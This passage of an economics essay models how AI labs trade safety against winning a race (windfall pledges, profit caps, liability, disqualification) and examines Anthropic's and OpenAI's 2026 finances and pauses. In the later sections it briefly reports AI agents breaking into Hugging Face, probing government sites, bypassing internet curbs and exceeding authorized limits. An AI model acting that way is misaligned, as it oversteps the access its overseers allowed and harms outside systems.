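Research continues even at the last share, 0.06% of a lab's computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months that share is more than all the computing power the lab had at the start. A less drastic rule, which could delay arrival by at most a year, would still leave a 47% risk.

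The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk. Ending the contest alone removes 63 of them, or 91%. Gan also tries the steps in the opposite order. He first keeps the contest but makes each lab count all the danger its research creates, instead of a third of it. The risk falls from 75% to 33%, and ending the contest then removes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

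These figures rest on assumptions rather than evidence about real firms. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research and chose *k* to produce that result. At that pace, *v* is 8.3% a month, while discounting and ignored danger together explain a hurdle of only 0.75%. The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5 points, and Gan acknowledges that this share is largely a result of the calibration.

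Other assumptions give different answers. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would explain 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. If that risk were below about 12%, or if the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of *k* would make labs settle on a share of one half. With a full-speed risk of 10%, they would want to go faster than that even if speed did not help them win. The formula for the hurdle is therefore more useful than the numbers, because it shows how the prize, the enterprise value and the number of labs combine, whatever their sizes.

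### Publishing findings and slowing down alone

Labs in this model would slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so faster research would no longer improve its chance of the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, bringing forward everyone's arrival and adding to the common danger in the same proportion. A lab would then weigh the whole danger of going faster against the benefit of arriving sooner, as the common rule does, and its hurdle would fall to *r*.

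Full publication is a stronger measure than letting outsiders monitor a lab's progress. Monitoring helps the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because they can respond to a rival's lead, while full publication prevents the lead from arising. It is also harder to achieve. Gan points out that a delay in publishing would restore part of the head start, that labs might keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. The last problem could be serious, because a rival that used the findings and published nothing would still have a reason to race.

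One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule allows, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three.

For a smaller cut, whether the other labs slow down depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals become more likely to win. If the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, which is three times *B* for three labs, the rivals also slow down a little, because their better chance of winning gives them more to lose. If the prize is smaller, they speed up to take advantage of the first lab's slowdown. A larger prize therefore makes all the labs faster to begin with, but it can also make them more willing to slow down when another lab does.

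Requiring more safety work without limiting speed only partly reduces the risk. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so he expects it to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

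Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. But his labs choose a research share once and cannot react to each other, so they cannot use the retaliation that sustains pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Those firms, however, have unlimited time to retaliate. If a lab discovered a year into an 18-month race that a rival had secretly sped up, it would have six months to respond, and matching the rival's speed might no longer be enough to erase the rival's lead.

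## Sharing or capping the prize, or tying it to safety

A voluntary pledge to go slowly is hard to keep while the prize for going fast stays the same. Several proposals would instead change the prize by having the winner share it, having investors accept a limit on it, or denying it to a firm that behaved unsafely.

### A promise to give away a windfall

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits that later turn out to be historically extreme. Their main aims were to help people who lose work to AI and to limit inequality, not to slow a race. Under their sample schedule, a firm would give away:

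- nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that.

A firm that earned 2% of world output would therefore give about 10% of its profits. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*. Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *d* measure how much worse a firm considers giving the winnings away than keeping them, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The firms then race as if their enmity were

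*e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

For a firm that cares only about its own gains, *d* equals *e*, because a winner that gives away the whole prize is no better off than a loser. With rents of 10, for example, pledging half of a prize of 40 reduces *e* from 0.8 to 0.67. The pledge works better if firms value the causes the donations support, since a loser then benefits from the winner's donations too.

Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, an *e* of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The table applies their formulas to this example. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything, and 0 means disaster.

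| Share of prize pledged | Disaster risk if firms value the causes (*d* = 0.2) | Average payoff | Disaster risk if firms don't value them (*d* = 0.5) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 | 22% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.77 | 4% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 |

Pledging 10%, the share a very profitable firm would owe under the sample schedule, hardly reduces the risk. Firms that don't yet know who is ahead would have to pledge everything to eliminate it. Two of them might turn out to be tied, and in this model tied firms drop all precautions for any prize, however small.

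### Would firms sign, and would they stay?

Firms that value the causes gain from every pledge in the table, but firms that don't would refuse to sign. With three firms instead of two, the payoff without a pledge falls to 0.46, so even firms with no interest in the causes would rather give everything away and get 0.50. More generally, Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

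They assume that the promise takes effect only if every rival signs. This prevents a firm from refusing to sign and still benefiting from the others' restraint, but it also lets a single holdout, perhaps in another country, block the whole agreement.

Once firms know who is ahead, a smaller pledge may be enough. In the same example, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.4 without a pledge. If it pledges 75% of the prize, it can be completely safe, and its average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.63 even if it doesn't value the causes.

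Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon an early pledge after learning their positions. This seems too optimistic, because their equations also imply that a leader far enough ahead to be safe without the pledge can only lose from it. If the firms in the table valued the causes and had pledged everything, the leader would prefer to cancel the agreement 64% of the time. Cancelling would reduce safety little, since these leaders would be almost or completely safe without the agreement. If all of them withdrew, the disaster risk would be only about 0.8%, but the causes would usually get nothing.

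In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated what such a promise would cost a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. The expected cost was about $650 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. For a firm with a 50% chance, the same method gives about $32 billion. Firms are therefore most likely to sign while the prize still seems unlikely.

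O'Keefe and colleagues also expect signing to win goodwill from employees, the public and governments. But they worry that investors would prefer firms that had not signed, and that a firm with profits that large might be powerful enough to evade the courts. They suggest paying the donations in shares, with new investors having first claim on profits, so that signatories could still raise money.

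The forum article *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the promise would mainly benefit the managers of the firms that signed. If managers could influence where the donations went, they would be directing money that would otherwise have belonged to shareholders. Winning might then be worth more to the managers, who decide how fast their firms go.

### Paying the losers

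The winner could instead share the prize with the firms it beat. This makes losing less bad for them, but whether it makes firms more careful depends on which firms qualify for a share.

In the basic two-firm model, firms with rents of 10 and a prize of 1,000 choose an accident risk of 0.49. Suppose a fund takes 200 from the winner and pays 200 to the loser if the loser has not had an accident. The gap between winning and losing falls to 600, every firm that avoids an accident receives at least 210, and the risk falls to 0.15. If a firm that has had an accident also receives the 200, the risk falls only to 0.48, because the payment no longer gives firms a reason to avoid accidents.

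A payment only to firms that have had an accident makes matters worse. With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, a rescue payment of 5 raises the risk from 0.25 to about 0.38. (Tan's follower, who needed almost half the prize when the possible disaster was severe, received its share only if the leader's system was safe.)

Sharing the prize with losers does less to discourage gambling. If all losers receive the same amount, only the winner gets more than that, so contestants in Fang and colleagues' model would gamble as much as before. In a contest with several prizes, raising only the worst performer's payment can even increase gambling. Generous payments could also attract firms that have little hope of winning, so a fund would need a way to exclude them.

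### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

A cap can discourage gambling by limiting the gain from the best outcomes. In the first banking example, the owners preferred a risky loan, which left them with 20 or nothing, to a safe one, which left them with 7. If a rule capped their return at 12, the risky loan would bring them only 6 on average, and they would choose the safe one.

OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently described them as "single digits" in 2021.

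A cap of 100 times the investment leaves a very large prize. Suppose that investors in two equal firms would get back exactly what they put in if their firm lost the race but avoided an accident. If we treat that amount as their rents, this cap allows a prize of 99 times the rents, and the risk in the basic model is still 0.49. A cap of 10 times reduces the risk to 0.39, and a cap of 3 times reduces it to zero.

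Capping one firm's prize also affects its rival's risk. If one firm's prize falls from 1,000 to 40 while its rival's stays at 1,000, with rents of 10 each, the capped firm's risk falls from 0.49 to 0.33 and its rival's falls from 0.49 to 0.41. But the less careful, uncapped firm now wins 58% of the time.

OpenAI's cap also gave the nonprofit that controlled the company a financial reason to gamble, because the nonprofit received money only if returns exceeded the caps. Suppose the investors' caps add up to 100, and the company can either earn 100 for certain or take a gamble that brings 180 or nothing with equal chances. The investors prefer the certain 100, while the nonprofit gets nothing from the safe choice and 40 on average from the gamble. The nonprofit's duty to its mission offered some protection, as did a rule that only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors'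 interests might conflict with that mission.

### What replaced the caps

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares. It said that caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI development, but not when there were many strong competitors. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that better access to capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

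The race models suggest almost the opposite conclusion about safety. A company with no serious rival has little reason to cut corners to finish first, so limiting the prize matters most when there are several rivals. But the change is easy to understand commercially, because a capped company has to compete for money with companies that offer investors unlimited gains. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms that signed their promise could face the same disadvantage.

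OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now benefit proportionally when the company's value rises. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, with additional ownership if the company reached a valuation milestone. A later Fortune article (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion, which implies that the Foundation owned about 26%. If the company's value rose by another $1 trillion, the Foundation would gain roughly $260 billion, ignoring any extra ownership or dilution. Under the old structure, it would have received the whole increase once all investors had reached their caps.

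The change therefore increased the prize for investors, but it also gave the Foundation, which is in control, a valuable stake that a disaster could destroy. In that respect, the Foundation has more reason to be careful than it did when it could gain financially only from extreme success.

### Prizes that are not money

Under a cap or the Windfall Clause, the leaders of a winning company could still gain other things they might want, such as fame, political influence and a large say in how other people use the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause would share the profits from advanced AI but not control over it.

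A leader who thinks rivals are reckless may also want to win for the sake of safety, in order to decide which precautions the most powerful system has. OpenAI partly addressed this motive in its 2019 announcement by saying that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing.

Suppose a firm's leaders value winning at 1,000, of which 400 is money and 600 is influence. A cap that cuts the money to 40 still leaves a prize of 640. If both firms have such leaders and rents of 10, the risk falls only from 0.49 to 0.48.

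Limits on how a company uses its control may therefore matter more than limits on its investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California gave OpenAI's nonprofit a veto over new models. If the nonprofit reliably blocked unsafe releases, skipping safety work would do less to help OpenAI win. But the nonprofit holds a very large stake in the company whose releases it would have to block.

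### Liability and what a firm can pay

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. In the basic model, a fine of *F* after an accident has the same effect as additional rents:

*r* = 1/2 − (*V* + *F*)/*W*.

With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, a fine of 10 would eliminate risk. But an accident in this model already costs the firm everything it has, so it couldn't pay the fine.

Steven Shavell analyzed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Such firms take too little care because they ignore the part of the harm that exceeds their assets. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly cover losses they would never have had to pay.

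Suppose an AI company owns assets worth 50 and could cause a disaster that costs other people 10,000. A precaution that costs 1 would reduce the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. It would save society 100 on average but save the company only 0.5, so the company would not take it. Doubling the legal penalty would make no difference, because the company cannot pay more than the 50 it owns.

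Liability can reduce risk more when an accident would otherwise leave the winner's prize untouched. With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, the risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 if courts could take everything, including the prize, from a firm that had an accident. Liability alone could not reduce the risk further, because the courts would have nothing more to take.

Owners could avoid this limit by putting money aside before the race and forfeiting it after an accident. That would give even a new firm something to lose, but no firm could set aside the full amount for a large enough disaster.

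### Disqualifying firms that take shortcuts

An authority could instead disqualify a firm if inspectors find that it has taken dangerous shortcuts, even without an accident. Even a firm with few assets could not escape this penalty, because it would lose its chance to win the prize.

Suppose that a firm's chance of disqualification equals the accident risk it chooses, and that a disqualified firm's prize does not go to its rival. In the basic model, neither firm would then take any risk, however large the prize, even if the firms had no rents.

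Inspectors would have to find the shortcuts before the winner collected the prize. A government might also hesitate to exclude a company whose product it wanted, especially if a foreign rival would take its place.

### Customers who pay for safety

Customers can make the prize depend on safety without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays fines.

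The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version, the provider pays nothing for accidents, but it still has a reason to prevent them because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, partly because an agency with fewer costly accidents wins customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. For example, extra training might cost the provider 10 and save ten agencies 1.5 each, or 15 in total. If the provider can collect only half of that saving, 7.5, in fees, it will not pay for the training.

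A larger market leads to more spending on safety in this model. If the agencies do the extra training and accidents per use fall in inverse proportion to training data, doubling the market raises the amount of data by about 41% and cuts accidents per use by about 29%. But total accidents still rise by about 41% because there are twice as many uses.

Higher fines also increase spending on safety if training can prevent most accidents. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes on the cost. Strict safety requirements also raise spending on safety, but may make the business unprofitable for the provider or the agencies.

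These results apply to frequent, modest failures that training can reduce. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race to build the technology first.

### Effects on the prize, the rents and the value of shortcuts

The next table applies several of these measures to two equal firms in the basic model. Where the winner donates money, neither firm values the causes that receive it.

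| Measure | What it changes | Risk with rents of 10 and a prize of 1,000 | Risk with no rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Winner donates half the prize | Prize | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Cap reduces the prize to 100 | Prize | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Winner gives 200 to a loser that has had no accident | Prize, and what a careful firm keeps | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Each firm sets aside 100 and forfeits it after an accident | Adds to existing rents | 0.39 | 0.40 |
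| Chance of disqualification is half the accident risk | Link between risk and winning | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Chance of disqualification equals the accident risk | Link between risk and winning | 0 | 0 |
| Customers' demand for safety halves the advantage of a shortcut | Link between risk and winning | 0 | 0 |

Donations and caps do little when the prize is far larger than the rents, and nothing when the firms have no rents. Payments to careful losers and money set aside in advance work better because they give firms something to lose. Disqualification and customer demand can work for a prize of any size, but only if inspectors or customers can recognize a shortcut in time. In this example, even inspectors who miss many shortcuts reduce the risk more than a cap that removes nine-tenths of the prize.

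## What AI developers had to lose and to win in 2025 and 2026

How an AI developer would respond to such measures depends on what it already has and what it expects to win. Outsiders learned much more about this in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, which has to describe the company's finances and business risks. Its main rival, OpenAI, is still private, so most figures for it come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

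### Large revenues but little profit

Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). The company's accounts fit this, with revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

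OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. In late September, unnamed sources put its annual run rate near $70 billion, a figure repeated in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). But third-quarter revenue was only $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to investor documents described in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin). Revenue had grown by about half since the previous quarter, so September was probably the best month, but steady growth at that pace would put September's run rate at only about $45 billion. Part of the gap may come from what each figure includes. *OpenAI* (onvista, 2026) estimates that counting sales through other companies' platforms would raise OpenAI's run rate to $61–63 billion, compared with just over $80 billion for Anthropic.

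Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much left after costs that could count as rent. Anthropic's operating loss was $8.1 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, a charge that grew because the company had become more valuable. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue.

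| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation divided by a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | 22 | 31 |

The figure for OpenAI's pay in shares comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

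Some of this spending pays for models that the companies have yet to release, so either could probably earn a profit for a while by selling only its current models. Still, the first premise of the franchise-value argument, that the rents already exist, is at best partly true of these two companies. It is truer of Google and Meta, which have advertising businesses to fall back on. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

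### What investors were paying for

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI had to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was below the $1.4 trillion it first sought but well above its March valuation of $852 billion (Nairametrics, 2026, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*).

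A rough calculation suggests that more than three-quarters of Anthropic's valuation at the offer price depends on growth that has not happened yet. Suppose that its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate and that it kept 20% of that revenue as profit forever. That margin is slightly better than the adjusted margin of 19% that *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports for its best quarter. The profit would be about $13.6 billion a year, worth $136 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, or 9% of the valuation. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash in September, and *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that it expected another $79.4 billion from the sale. This cash makes up another 14% of the valuation.

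As with banks, the share price doesn't show whether that growth is a rent or a prize, so the same valuation is compatible with very careful and very reckless behavior. If Anthropic could collect all the growth by being careful, it would have $1.5 trillion to lose and no prize to gamble for. If instead the growth will go to the winner of a race against one equal rival, and investors ignore accidents, Anthropic has about $350 billion to lose and an even chance of winning a prize of about $2.3 trillion. The prize-to-rent ratio is then 6.6, and firms in the basic model would accept an accident risk of about 0.35.

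Valuations also respond quickly to news about growth. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). An owner who has seen some investors cut the company's valuation by a quarter without any accident may worry at least as much about slow growth as about safety.

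### Whether caution protects the business

The second premise is that a careful firm keeps its rents. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers might have stayed with the older models if Anthropic had released nothing newer, but only if rivals had nothing better. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't take them.

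Large spending commitments make a slowdown more dangerous. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within a year. OpenAI owes about $750 billion by 2030. Onvista calculates that OpenAI would take in $853 billion by then if its revenue grew by 50% a year, but $746 billion if it grew by 40%, and the company has to pay its other costs out of the same revenue. OpenAI has other money to draw on, but for a developer with commitments like these, as for the bank with a faster rival, caution reduces one danger and increases another.

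Refusing business also costs money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, which would be roughly $2 billion over nine months. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted use, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court battle that followed. That dispute was about how customers use AI, and a company can be strict about this while still developing its models as fast as it can.

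### Whether an accident would take the profits away

Both companies had serious accidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers, during a test of their hacking abilities (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Yet both companies' revenue grew by about half in the quarter that included July. It might have grown faster without the accidents, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

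A worse accident could still ruin a developer, even if it happened at another company. Anthropic warned investors that a major incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's own caution could not fully protect its business from that. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe, so the company would probably be judgment-proof.

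Owners can escape some of the loss by selling their shares before an accident. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and that the founders and other large holders must wait up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. These restrictions give the largest owners a reason to avoid an accident in the first year. After that, owners who sell will collect part of the expected profits even if the company never earns them.

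### How long a lead lasts

If rivals soon catch up with the leader, being first may not bring a large prize. The research institute Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. It also estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson argue that the supposed race between America and China has no finish line, and they explain why leads in AI are short. Researchers publish their findings and change employers, and a developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has said that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A released model can also show rivals that an approach works, even if its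 developer keeps the method secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had built the model. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model of the same kind.

Some technological leads last much longer. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their factories are expensive and their skills are hard to copy. The huge commitments to buy computing power may be partly an attempt to build such a lead.

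A short lead can still be profitable. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic received almost two-thirds of the money customers spent there. Some customers evidently pay much more for what they consider the best model. However, prices for processing text have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, so a developer has to keep producing better models to continue charging high prices.

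How long a lead lasts can determine whether it is worth a gamble. Suppose a lead adds $20 billion a year to the profits of a firm whose existing rents are worth $50 billion. A four-month lead is worth about $7 billion, far below the $100 billion at which firms in the basic model begin to take risks. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent lead is worth $200 billion, and firms would accept a risk of 0.25 to get it.

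The main argument that a lead could be permanent is that AI may soon speed up AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next one faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Faster progress makes the same delay a much larger gap in capability. A rival four months behind has 79% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 6% if it doubles every month.

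Yet the rival in this example reaches the leader's present level four months later. The leader gains a permanent advantage only if it uses those months to shut the rival out, for example by taking its customers or its supply of chips, or if its progress accelerates in a way the rival can never repeat. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be so explosive. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

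Developers' choices depend on what they believe they would win by coming first and lose by coming second, whether or not they are right. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in an updated filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress," although no current model had done so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improvement. A company that believed this would expect to win a very large prize if it came first and to lose its existing business if it came second.

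### Promises and pauses

If fear of losing rents makes developers careful, they should slow down after an accident that threatens their business, even if their rivals don't. If developers act mainly to win the race, they should slow down only when they have a safe lead or their rivals slow down too. These predictions differ most for a developer that has just had a serious accident and has rivals close behind.

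Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches what the race explanation predicts. Anthropic's business was growing quickly at the time, so it had more to lose from an accident than when it made the promise. It may have thought that it was more likely to lose that business by pausing than through an accident.

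OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits the fear of losing rents better. On August 18, it said it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools such as web browsers. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) connected this pause to incidents over the summer, while *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) described a more recent incident. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

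OpenAI does not seem to have had a safe lead when it did this. It was earning less than Anthropic, and Jin reports OpenAI had cut prices to win business customers. But the August pauses were short compared with the seven weeks that typically pass between changes of lead, and OpenAI still began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Either company may have found it easier to slow down because the other was doing so.

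A withheld product is stronger evidence, since it can cost a company sales immediately. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi, writing a month later, considered clearly the best model available, so OpenAI held back despite a strong commercial reason to respond. However, a model that exceeds its authority may simply be a bad product. The decision also looks more like a delay than a retreat, because thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2.

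In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted Fudenberg and Koh's model. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. One would expect this from a company that fears both an accident and its rivals.

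On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, however, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He mentioned no condition about rivals and said that the company would not give in to business pressure. That sounds much stricter than the February policy, though Anthropic has not yet had to act on the promise while a rival is ahead.

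### Other reasons to slow down

Government investigations could also explain some of this caution. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection and competition agency, was already examining leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). A Senate investigation of OpenAI followed in September. Companies under investigation may be cautious partly because they fear losing rents, since an authority that finds fault can take profits away. But a company may also pause to appear cooperative, then return to its previous speed when attention fades.

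Both companies were also raising money. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, more than three months before Amodei's essay, that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. OpenAI was seeking new investors in September and had put off its own public offering. Another accident just before a share sale would have been very expensive, so both companies had a reason to be unusually careful for a few months. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are also weak evidence of lasting caution, because companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as a finance professor pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

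The people in charge may mean what they say about the dangers of AI. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed that would want to slow down even if the company had no profits to protect. Anthropic's structure gives such beliefs more influence than an ordinary company's would. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders who wanted to go faster could not outvote them.

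Conviction and commercial interest can also both lead a developer to propose that everyone slow down. A slowdown lets a developer that is ahead keep its lead and gives one that is falling behind time to recover. Anthropic was in both positions in September. It had more revenue than OpenAI, but thezvi thought its models had recently become weaker relative to OpenAI's.

Nearly all the pauses and calls for restraint came between August and November 2026, when the companies faced accidents, investigations and anxious investors at the same time. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast they would otherwise have gone, and they may have influenced each other's caution. It would be more revealing if a developer kept a profitable model off the market for many months while a rival was ahead and releasing its own, with no investigation under way and no shares to sell. Anthropic has completed its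 offering, so there may be a better test the next time it falls behind and has a model it isn't sure is safe.
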